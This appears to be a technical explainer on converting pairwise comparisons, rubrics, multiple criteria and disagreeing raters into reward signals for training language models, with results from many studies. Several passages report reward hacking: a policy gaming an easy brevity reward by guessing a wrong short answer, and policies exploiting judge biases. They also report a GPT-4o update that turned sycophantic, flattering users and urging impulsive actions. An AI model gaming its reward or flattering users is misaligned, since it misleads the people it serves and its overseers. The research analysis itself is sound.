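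In the test on fixed answers, DPO used less of each ranking, so the loss was not the only difference. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared two losses that both used the full ranking, though in simulated robotics instead of language. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five images of a robot arm by progress on a task. The researchers then fitted reward models either to whole rankings with Plackett–Luce or to all the implied pairs with Bradley–Terry. Across three tasks and three list lengths, none of the nine differences in the robot's success rate was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With only five runs per setting and large variation between runs, the experiment could have detected only a big difference. Still, the results do not suggest that a developer who already uses all the pairs would gain much from switching to Plackett–Luce.

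### Win rates as rewards

Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO need a number for each answer. The simplest number to get from comparisons is the win rate. The judge compares every pair in the group, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A beats the other three, so its reward is 1. B wins two of three, C wins one and D wins none. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.37, which gives these advantages after GRPO's usual normalisation:

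| Answer | Rating | Advantage from ratings | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 4 | +0.33 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 4 | +0.33 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | −1.67 | 0 | −1.34 |

With the same judge and the same answers, training on the ratings makes C more likely, while training on the win rates makes it less likely. The comparisons show that B beats C, which the ratings don't, but they leave out how far C is ahead of D. C therefore has an above-average rating but ranks below the middle of the group.

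Any four answers in a strict order get these same four advantages, whether their ratings would be 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7 or 5, 2, 1.5 and 1. A group of nearly equal answers therefore produces a full-strength update even if the judge's order is mostly guesswork. When the rewards are ratings, dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation protects against this. It doesn't help with win rates, because they have the same spread in every strictly ordered group. However, comparisons can still produce a training signal when the judge would have rated every answer a 4.

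Equal or nearly equal scores are a common problem late in training. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a judge's scores for one group crowd into a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, as the policy improves. In an example from their training, repeated scores for the same answers varied about as much as scores for different answers. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns much of that noise into advantages. Zhang and colleagues expect comparisons to be more stable. This is plausible for subtle differences in quality, but Tripathi and colleagues found that judges are also more easily swayed by an assertive style when they compare answers directly.

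### Five kinds of tournament

A full round robin takes 28 comparisons for a group of 8 answers and 120 for a group of 16, and the judge must make these comparisons for every prompt throughout training. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried formats that need fewer comparisons, for agents that plan trips or write research reports using software tools. In each format, the judge reads both agents' reasoning, tool calls and final answers, and scores them together against a rubric. It evaluates each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer it reads first, so each comparison takes two evaluations.

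- In the **round robin**, every answer meets every other, and win rates determine the ranking.
- In **anchor-based ranking**, the policy writes one answer by taking the most likely token at every step. Each of the other answers meets only this anchor, and their scores in those comparisons determine the ranking.
- In **seeded single elimination**, the anchor comparisons supply a provisional ranking. A knockout bracket follows, with the top seed facing the bottom seed. Answers rank by how long they survive, and average scores separate those that go out in the same round.
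- In **double elimination**, the draw is random and an answer goes out after two defeats.
- In the **Swiss system**, answers with the same record meet in each of about log₂N rounds, and nobody goes out. Total wins determine the ranking, with the opponents' wins as a tiebreak.

The final rank, counted from 0 for the best, becomes the reward 1 − rank/(N−1). For A, B, C and D this gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 again. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each format, in groups of eight, and compared its travel plans with reference plans from strong closed models:

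| Format | Comparisons, 8 answers | Comparisons, 16 answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor-based ranking | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded single elimination ranks answers nearly as accurately as a round robin. Their evidence is indirect, because the win rates measure the performance of the trained policies, not the accuracy of the rankings. The two formats also differed more on some kinds of task than they did on average. The seeded format did better on searches for nearby places (69.9% against 66.3%) and worse on planning routes (16.9% against 23.3%). Each kind of task had 50 test requests, so chance could explain either gap.

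Seeding should help because it keeps the strongest answers from meeting in the first round, provided that the anchor comparisons identify them. In a random draw of eight answers, the second best has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round. If the judge never errs, the second best loses that match and ranks fifth at best. This gives it a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely.

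The anchor-based format takes the least computation and still gave most of the improvement, but it never compares two answers that both beat the anchor with each other. Zhang and colleagues adopted the seeded format and found that the win rate rose from 20.8% with groups of 2 to 32.5% with groups of 8 and 41.8% with groups of 16. Larger groups also require generating and comparing more answers per prompt, so part of this gain may come from the extra computation.

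Ordinary GRPO, which scores each answer separately, stayed at 16.4% on the same test. On a second test, which used research reports, the ArenaRL model won 64.3% of its comparisons and GRPO's model won 25.2%. GRPO's figure covers only the 17% of tasks on which its model finished an answer, while ArenaRL's covers 99%. These gaps are too large to be chance, but they don't isolate the effect of comparing answers instead of scoring them, because the judge that scored single answers was given only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge was also given the reasoning and tool calls. The training judge was also one of the two models that judged the tests, although the test verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time.

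### Changing only the conversion

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison. Every method used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, training prompts and 72-billion-parameter judge, with eight answers per prompt. GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven items for each prompt. The methods differed only in how they turned the judge's feedback into rewards.

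In the tournament method, the judge picks the better answer from each randomly drawn pair. Winners get a point and advance until one answer is left, which takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls for eight answers. The champion ends with three points, the runner-up with two, the losing semifinalists with one each and the rest with none. The method repeats the tournament with new draws, for M runs in total, then adds up each answer's points and rescales the totals so that the answer with the most points gets 1 and the one with the fewest gets 0. In a second version, the judge picks two answers to advance from each randomly drawn group of four, which takes 3 calls per tournament. All methods also add a reward for following the required format.

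Yang and colleagues tested the policies on Deep Research Bench, a set of tasks that require long research reports. The untrained policy scored 32.1.

| Conversion | Judge calls per prompt | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score, GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| One overall score, Dr. GRPO | 8 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| A score per rubric item, GRPO | 40–56 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| A score per rubric item, Dr. GRPO | 40–56 | 37.0 | 37.5 |
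| A score per rubric item, GDPO | 40–56 | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate in a full round robin | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament of pairs, M = 1 | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Tournament of pairs, M = 2 | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Tournament of pairs, M = 3 | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Tournament of pairs, M = 4 | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Tournament of pairs, M = 8 | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |
| Groups of four, M = 1 | 3 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
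| Groups of four, M = 2 | 6 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Groups of four, M = 3 | 9 | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Groups of four, M = 4 | 12 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| Groups of four, M = 8 | 24 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

Training on comparisons worked better than training on single scores in nearly every setting. The exception was GDPO, which normalises its rewards separately and caught up with the round robin in the second epoch. The policy trained with GRPO on one overall score finished at the same level as the untrained policy.

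The evidence for tournaments over a full round robin is weaker. The best of ten tournaments scored 55.1 after the second epoch, but the ten averaged 51.8, about one point above the round robin. Their average lead after the first epoch was similar. More repeats did not steadily improve the results. With pairs, M = 3 scored best after the first epoch and worst after the second. With groups of four, M = 8 scored worst after the first epoch and best after the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that different formats suit different stages of training. However, each number comes from a single training run, and differences this large between neighbouring settings could also be ordinary variation between runs. The judge always chose its most likely output, so a repeat adds information only through a new draw or a new order of presentation.

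Tournaments do not always take fewer judge calls than a round robin. Four repeats with pairs take as many calls, and eight take twice as many. When tournaments did reduce the number of calls, training time fell by a smaller proportion. Training took 89 hours with the round robin, 68 with three repeats of the tournament and 60 with one, compared with an average of 11 for the methods that score each answer separately.

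If tournaments do have an advantage, cheaper ranking may not be the reason, because points from a knockout are a different reward from a win rate. With a judge that never errs and many repeats, the average points lead to these advantages for eight answers:

| Answer's true place | Round robin | Tournament of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | +1.53 | +2.32 |
| 2nd | +1.09 | +0.60 |
| 4th | +0.22 | −0.21 |
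| 8th | −1.53 | −0.96 |

The tournament concentrates the reward on the winner, since only the best answer can win every round. ArenaRL avoids this by spacing its rewards evenly by rank. An experiment that applied the tournament's reward spacing to round-robin rankings would show whether the tournament helps because of the extra weight on the winner.

The same 72-billion-parameter model judged the answers in training and in the main evaluation, so a policy could have scored well by fitting that judge's biases. Yang and colleagues checked for this by having a different model, from the Qwen3 family, evaluate the first-epoch policies. Four tournament-trained policies scored 38.6 to 43.1, the one trained on round-robin win rates scored 35.5, and those trained on single scores reached at most 33.5. The results barely changed when this evaluation was repeated three times. That shows the judge was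 consistent, but not that a second training run would give the same result. The check did not include second-epoch policies, and the two judges may share some biases because both are Qwen models.

The differences were also much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a test of answers for medical professionals. Policies trained with tournaments scored 51.1 to 52.5, the policy trained with the round robin scored 51.7, and those trained with single scores scored 48.2 to 50.6. Only one of the four tournament settings beat the round robin.

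### Missing information about the group's level

The average win rate in a group is always one half, so the least dangerous of four dangerous answers to a medical question still gets an advantage of +1.34. GRPO's advantages don't reflect the group's overall quality when they are computed from ratings either. But a developer can tell from ratings, unlike win rates, that all the answers are bad, and can then discard the group or add better answers to it.

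For the same reason, a developer can't tell from relative rewards whether training is working. An average rating that climbs from 3 to 4 suggests progress, though the policy may be exploiting the judge. The average win rate stays at one half whether the policy improves, stagnates or gets worse, because its answers are compared with each other and change together. Yang and colleagues therefore used the reward curve only to check that the computation was running normally, and relied on outside tests to compare policies. ArenaRL's anchor doesn't solve the problem, since the current policy generates it. A fixed set of opponents, such as the starting model's answers that Fu and colleagues used as references, would solve it until the policy beats them nearly every time.

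## How are several criteria combined into one signal?

A good answer usually has to be correct, harmless, clear and not too long. A developer can train a reward model or prompt a judge to score each criterion, but a policy update needs one number per answer, so the developer has to combine the scores.

### What a weighted sum hides

The usual method multiplies each criterion's score by a weight and adds the results:

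$$r(x,y) \;=\; \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

When scores are combined as a weighted sum, a high enough score on any criterion that has some weight can offset a failure on another. Suppose one reward model scores answers to a medical question for helpfulness and another scores them for harmlessness, with zero marking an acceptable answer on both scales. A thorough but dangerous answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while a safe answer scores 0 on both. With equal weights, both totals are 0, so training doesn't favor the safe answer. If harmlessness gets 60% of the weight, the dangerous answer's total falls to −0.6. But an equally dangerous answer with a helpfulness score of 5 would total 0.2 and still beat the safe one.

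Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform the scores before adding them. They subtract the score of a reference answer and take the logarithm of the logistic function:

$$u(x,y) \;=\; \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y_k^{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each σ is the probability that a judge prefers the answer to the reference on that criterion. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the total is the logarithm of the chance that the answer beats the reference on every criterion.

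| Centred scores | Plain sum | Chance of beating both references | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.5% | −3.10 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 25% | −1.39 |

The balanced answer now scores higher than the dangerous one. With β = 1, the best policy raises the balanced answer's probability 5.5 times as much as the dangerous answer's. For the dangerous answer, a small improvement in harmlessness adds 20 times as much to the combined reward as the same improvement in helpfulness. Unlike the sigmoid used to shape a single reward, the log-sigmoid doesn't flatten low scores, so it still penalizes a failure in full.

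Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given answer, the verdicts on different criteria are independent. If the judges who find the balanced answer helpful are the same ones who find it harmless, its chance of passing both tests is 50%, not 25%.

The choice of reference answer also largely replaces weights in setting the balance between criteria. If the reference for helpfulness is low, the helpfulness score flattens early and training concentrates on harmlessness. The researchers used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness, and a high percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt as the reference for helpfulness.

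They then used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, and compared the log-sigmoid sum with the best of nine weighted sums. At every KL divergence, the log-sigmoid policy beat the starting model's median answer on both criteria more often than the weighted-sum policy did. This test favors the log-sigmoid sum, which was designed for that goal. But the advantage appeared even when the policy had barely moved from the starting model and had little chance to exploit the reward models, so it didn't come only from flattening unreliable high scores.

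### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer can also maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe and then rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model C, with an extra classification loss that pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. The labels therefore supply the zero point that comparisons leave undetermined, and a limit needs one. The objective is

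$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where d sets how strict the limit is. In practice, the policy maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] + d), which is still a weighted sum, but training keeps adjusting the weight λ. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adaptive weight, according to GPT-4. After three rounds of the full method, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also found its answers more helpful. Each round brought new human labels, and the later ones added prompts written to provoke unsafe answers, so the limit doesn't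 account for all of the improvement.

The limit applies to the average cost. If d = 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 satisfy it, because their average is −0.1. Safe answers to some prompts can therefore offset a dangerous answer to another, as helpfulness could offset danger in the weighted sum. Dai and colleagues wanted a limit on every answer but considered that difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that tighten the condition. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average.

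### Adding up a rubric or scoring it as a whole

Rubrics multiply the number of criteria and change them from prompt to prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 yes/no criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually from a reference answer, and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. They compared two ways to get a reward. In the explicit version, a judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

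$$r(x,y) \;=\; \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10.

One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. It has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose earns 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. An answer with the right dose that leaves out the step-by-step calculation and the reason for a partial correction earns 3.9/5.3 = 0.74. The explicit reward is higher for the answer with the wrong dose. A judge that gives one overall score can treat the dose as decisive, but nobody can check how it weighed the criteria.

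Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The single overall score worked best, and they say fixed weighted sums may be brittle. Compared with a 1–10 rating without a rubric, the overall score gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may explain part of the larger gain.

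In a separate experiment, they trained on some HealthBench prompts and tested on others:

| What the judge saw when giving its single score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

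A reference answer alone provides much of the improvement. But a rubric also helped without one, and in a related test, rubrics that GPT-4o-mini wrote for itself without a reference led to a score of 32.7%. Spelling out the criteria therefore seems to improve a judge's scores even when it adds no outside knowledge. The importance labels mattered less. Removing them raised the score from 37.2% with the full rubric to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

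Whether a single score works best is unsettled. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with research reports, GRPO did better with a separate score for each rubric item than with one overall score.

### Normalising each criterion separately

GRPO normally adds the scores for each criterion and then normalises the totals, which can discard information. Suppose a policy writes two answers and a judge checks them against two yes/no criteria. If one answer passes neither and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second answer passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are still −1 and +1.

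The method in *GDPO* normalises each criterion within the group before adding:

$$A_i \;=\; \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{ik} - \mathrm{mean}_k}{\mathrm{std}_k}$$

The advantages are then −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second. (The paper's figures are 0.71 and 1.41 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) A final normalisation across the batch stops the updates from growing as developers add criteria. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had proposed normalising each criterion by its own variance, so that criteria with widely spread scores don't dominate.

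GDPO doesn't recover every difference between answers. With equal weights, it produces no signal for three answers that each pass exactly one of two criteria, because each answer's gain on one criterion cancels its loss on the other. GDPO's developers expect it to produce a signal in this case.

Separate normalisation also gives extra weight to rare successes, whether or not they matter. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and one of the wrong answers is the only one with a required heading. That answer scores +2.65 for the heading and −1 for correctness, a total of +1.65. A correct answer without the heading gets a total of +0.62. A plain sum would have given both answers the same reward.

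Over five runs of the tool-use experiment, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy to an average of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO. The average share of correctly formatted outputs was also about four percentage points higher with GDPO. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model. On programming problems with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but training with GDPO led to fewer bugs and fewer responses over the length limit.

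### When one criterion is easier than another

The mathematics experiments in *GDPO* reveal a problem that normalisation doesn't solve. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. These are results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

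| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both GRPO and GDPO made the model less accurate than it was before training. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers was more effective, and with GDPO it produced the only model whose answers became both shorter and more accurate on this test. GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller on the easier test sets, and with the ordinary length reward GRPO was slightly ahead on a few of them.

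Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why training favors the easier criterion. When correctness and brevity are each worth a point, a short guess always gets the brevity point, while a careful solution gets the correctness point only if it succeeds. If careful solutions succeed 90% of the time but are always too long, they average 0.9 points, compared with 1 for the guess. They prove that, in a simplified model of GRPO, any rule that treats the two criteria alike leads the policy to always choose the easy behavior, even if it starts out mostly solving problems. In one of their runs, a policy trained on the sum of both rewards was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, and its eight-token response gave only "1" instead of the correct answer, 4.

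Their remedy also gives the secondary reward only when the answer meets the primary criterion. To choose the primary criterion, they train briefly on each one alone and pick the one that changes the policy least, because they expect easily exploited rewards to change a policy more. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gated reward solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% for the plain sum. Its responses were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Normalised and constrained combinations also lost a lot of accuracy in their tests, which suggests that GDPO or a cost limit may be unreliable when one criterion is much easier to meet.

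Gating, which gives the secondary reward only when a response meets the primary criterion, is simple when a program can check that criterion. If a judge gives a graded score instead, the developer has to choose a cut-off, and a policy that exploits the judge's errors on the primary criterion also receives the secondary reward.

### A matrix of win rates

Developers can also compare answers on each criterion separately. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to compare every pair in a group of eight answers on each of three to five rubric criteria. The results form a matrix with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion, and each entry is the answer's win rate on that criterion. Unlike tournament rewards, which rank whole answers, the matrix shows on which criteria each answer is strong or weak.

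The weights depend partly on the matrix. After rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1, Shen and colleagues give criterion k a weight proportional to

$$\sigma_k \sum_{\ell \neq k} (1 - \rho_{k\ell})$$

where σ_k is now the column's standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between two columns. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the answers clearly, and less if it mostly repeats another. They blend these weights with the importance points in the rubric.

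To get one reward, they scale and weight the columns of M, then build two imaginary answers from the best and the worst value in each column. If an answer is at distance D⁺ from the best profile and D⁻ from the worst, its reward is

$$r \;=\; \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

In their example, eight poems about lasting love, the best poem has distances of 0.013 and 0.232 and a reward of 0.95.

Shen and colleagues' claim that distances keep strengths from cancelling weaknesses is only partly true. Take two equally weighted criteria on the same scale, where the best profile is (1, 1) and the worst is (0, 0). A balanced answer at (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.60, beating an uneven one at (0.9, 0.3), which scores 0.57. Among weaker answers, the uneven one wins: (0.7, 0.1) scores 0.43, while (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.40. The log-sigmoid sum favors the balanced answer in both pairs.

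They trained Qwen3 8B on 2,560 prompts and averaged its scores on four benchmarks of open-ended answers:

| Judgments | Conversion | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons on each criterion | MatrixReward | 63.0 |
| Overall comparisons | Win rate (best pairwise baseline) | 61.8 |
| Comparisons on each criterion | Weighted average of win rates | 59.8 |
| Ratings on each criterion | MatrixReward | 57.9 |
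| Overall ratings | DAPO, a GRPO variant (best pointwise baseline) | 56.1 |
| Ratings on each criterion | GDPO | 55.6 |
| Overall ratings | GRPO | 54.8 |

Most of MatrixReward's lead over the pointwise methods comes from using comparisons instead of ratings. Splitting the judgment into criteria did not help by itself, since a weighted average of the win rates on each criterion did worse than one overall comparison per pair. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that letting a judge combine the criteria works better than using a fixed sum.

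Qwen3.6-35B-A3B judged the answers both in training and on all four benchmarks, so some of these gains may reflect that model's preferences. The comparison and rating versions of MatrixReward differed by 13 points on AlpacaEval 2, where the judge compares answers directly, but by less than 2 on WildBench and WritingBench. MatrixReward beats the best pairwise baseline but needs 112 judge calls per group with four criteria, compared with 28 for the baseline. Judging all the criteria in one call per pair also takes 28 calls and scored 62.2.

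Other methods adjust the weights during training. The method in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shifts weight toward criteria that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving, and the paper reports consistent gains over fixed weights. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, this method averaged 52.2, below ordinary GRPO, but they had to adapt it to rubrics that change with every prompt, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

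### User feedback as an added reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and made other changes involving memory and fresher data.

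Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers. The weakening is plausible because a new reward can dilute an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. When two uncorrelated rewards vary equally and GRPO divides their sum by its standard deviation, each has only 71% of the influence it would have alone. OpenAI did not disclose its weights or how it scales rewards.

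OpenAI's account also can't isolate the effect of the clicks, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no comparison with a model trained on everything except the new signal. Its tests before launch missed the problem partly because they measured something similar to what training had rewarded. The small number of users who tried the model in a trial liked it, and OpenAI used thumbs-up rates among its measures in such trials. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. It now treats such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

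In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested how changing the weight on one reward affects a model's behavior. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a response a heart emoji, which happens to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, changing only the weight on this reward and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 increased heart reactions by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

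The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, and strong optimization led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and a heart is a different signal from a thumbs-up. They found that the heart model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely react warmly to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias.

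## What does the signal represent when people disagree?

Raters can disagree, just as criteria can conflict, but developers rarely keep a separate score for each rater's preferences. They usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward to them. The fitting procedure then resolves disagreements by a voting rule that the developer may not have chosen deliberately.

### One reward for five raters

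Suppose five raters each compare every pair of three answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Result | Observed share | Share predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. But B wins seven comparisons in total, while A wins six and C wins two, so the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest reward, at 1.55, compared with 1.24 for A and 0 for C. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy answers B 51% of the time and A 38%, even though a majority prefers A to B.

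When the loss is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, which means each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with the reward, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this always happens when data is unlimited, all pairs are equally common and each answer's reward can be set independently. The rewards then rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average share of wins against the others. IPO's reward and the win rates within a group of answers are also Borda counts.

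B may well be the better choice, because no rater put it last, while two of the five put A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics of the Borda count object that this rewards blandness.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the three who prefer A claim to rank the answers A, C, B, then B drops to four wins and C rises to five. A still has six, so it now gets the highest reward.

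### The mix of pairs can change the winner

The result depends on which answers the raters see. If a developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the same pool, the reward follows a Borda count weighted by how common each answer is in the pool. In the example, B's advantage comes from its unanimous wins over C. If C makes up less than a fifth of the pool, A gets the highest reward, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

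Paraphrases can have the same effect. Suppose the pool contains four wordings of A and one each of B and C, and raters are indifferent between the wordings of A. C is then only a sixth of the pool, so A wins. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-duplicates of their most likely answers, so the reward partly reflects which model wrote the candidates. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can correct this.

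Developers also change the voting rule when they replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this common step turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. A beats two others, B beats one and C beats none, so A gets the highest reward.

Most datasets have only one judgment per pair, which makes the outcome partly random. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that reward learning follows the majority in this case, but the "majority" for each pair is then a single person. If a different random rater judges each of the three pairs, A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even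 though every rater's ranking is consistent and so is the majority's.

### When the majority has no consistent order

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater votes on every pair. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. It predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if nobody had a preference.

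*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to argue against optimizing a single reward. If the first group grows to 34% and the other two each shrink to 33%, A's reward exceeds B's by about 0.013. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always answers A, and a tiny change in the population could switch it to another answer. The penalty considerably reduces both effects. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy answers A 38% of the time, B 33% and C 29%.

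Munos and colleagues propose training a preference model instead, which reads two answers and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. It can represent cycles because it doesn't have to give each answer a single score. The policy then comes from a game between two players, each of whom chooses a policy and tries to have its answers preferred:

$$\pi^* \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

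Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that an answer from π beats an answer from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching policies. No other policy beats it more than half the time. For the even cycle, it chooses each answer with a probability of one-third. For the 34–33–33 split, it chooses A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%. For the original five raters, it always chooses A. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

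A drawback of the Nash policy is that people who ask the same question may get different answers at random. It also follows the majority even when a minority has much more at stake.

### Playing toward the equilibrium

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty of strength τ for each player and find the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD. In each round, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference policy:

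$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}, \qquad \tilde\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$$

The step size η sets how strongly an answer's chance of beating the blend affects the probability of generating that answer. The latest policy provably approaches the equilibrium. Many older algorithms guarantee this only for an average of all past policies, which would take a lot of memory to store for a language model.

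Munos and colleagues tested a version of the method on summarization, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version beat a policy trained on an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time. The result depended heavily on the opponent used in training. A policy trained only against itself won 48.9% of its comparisons with the reward-trained policy, and one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%. They caution that the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better.

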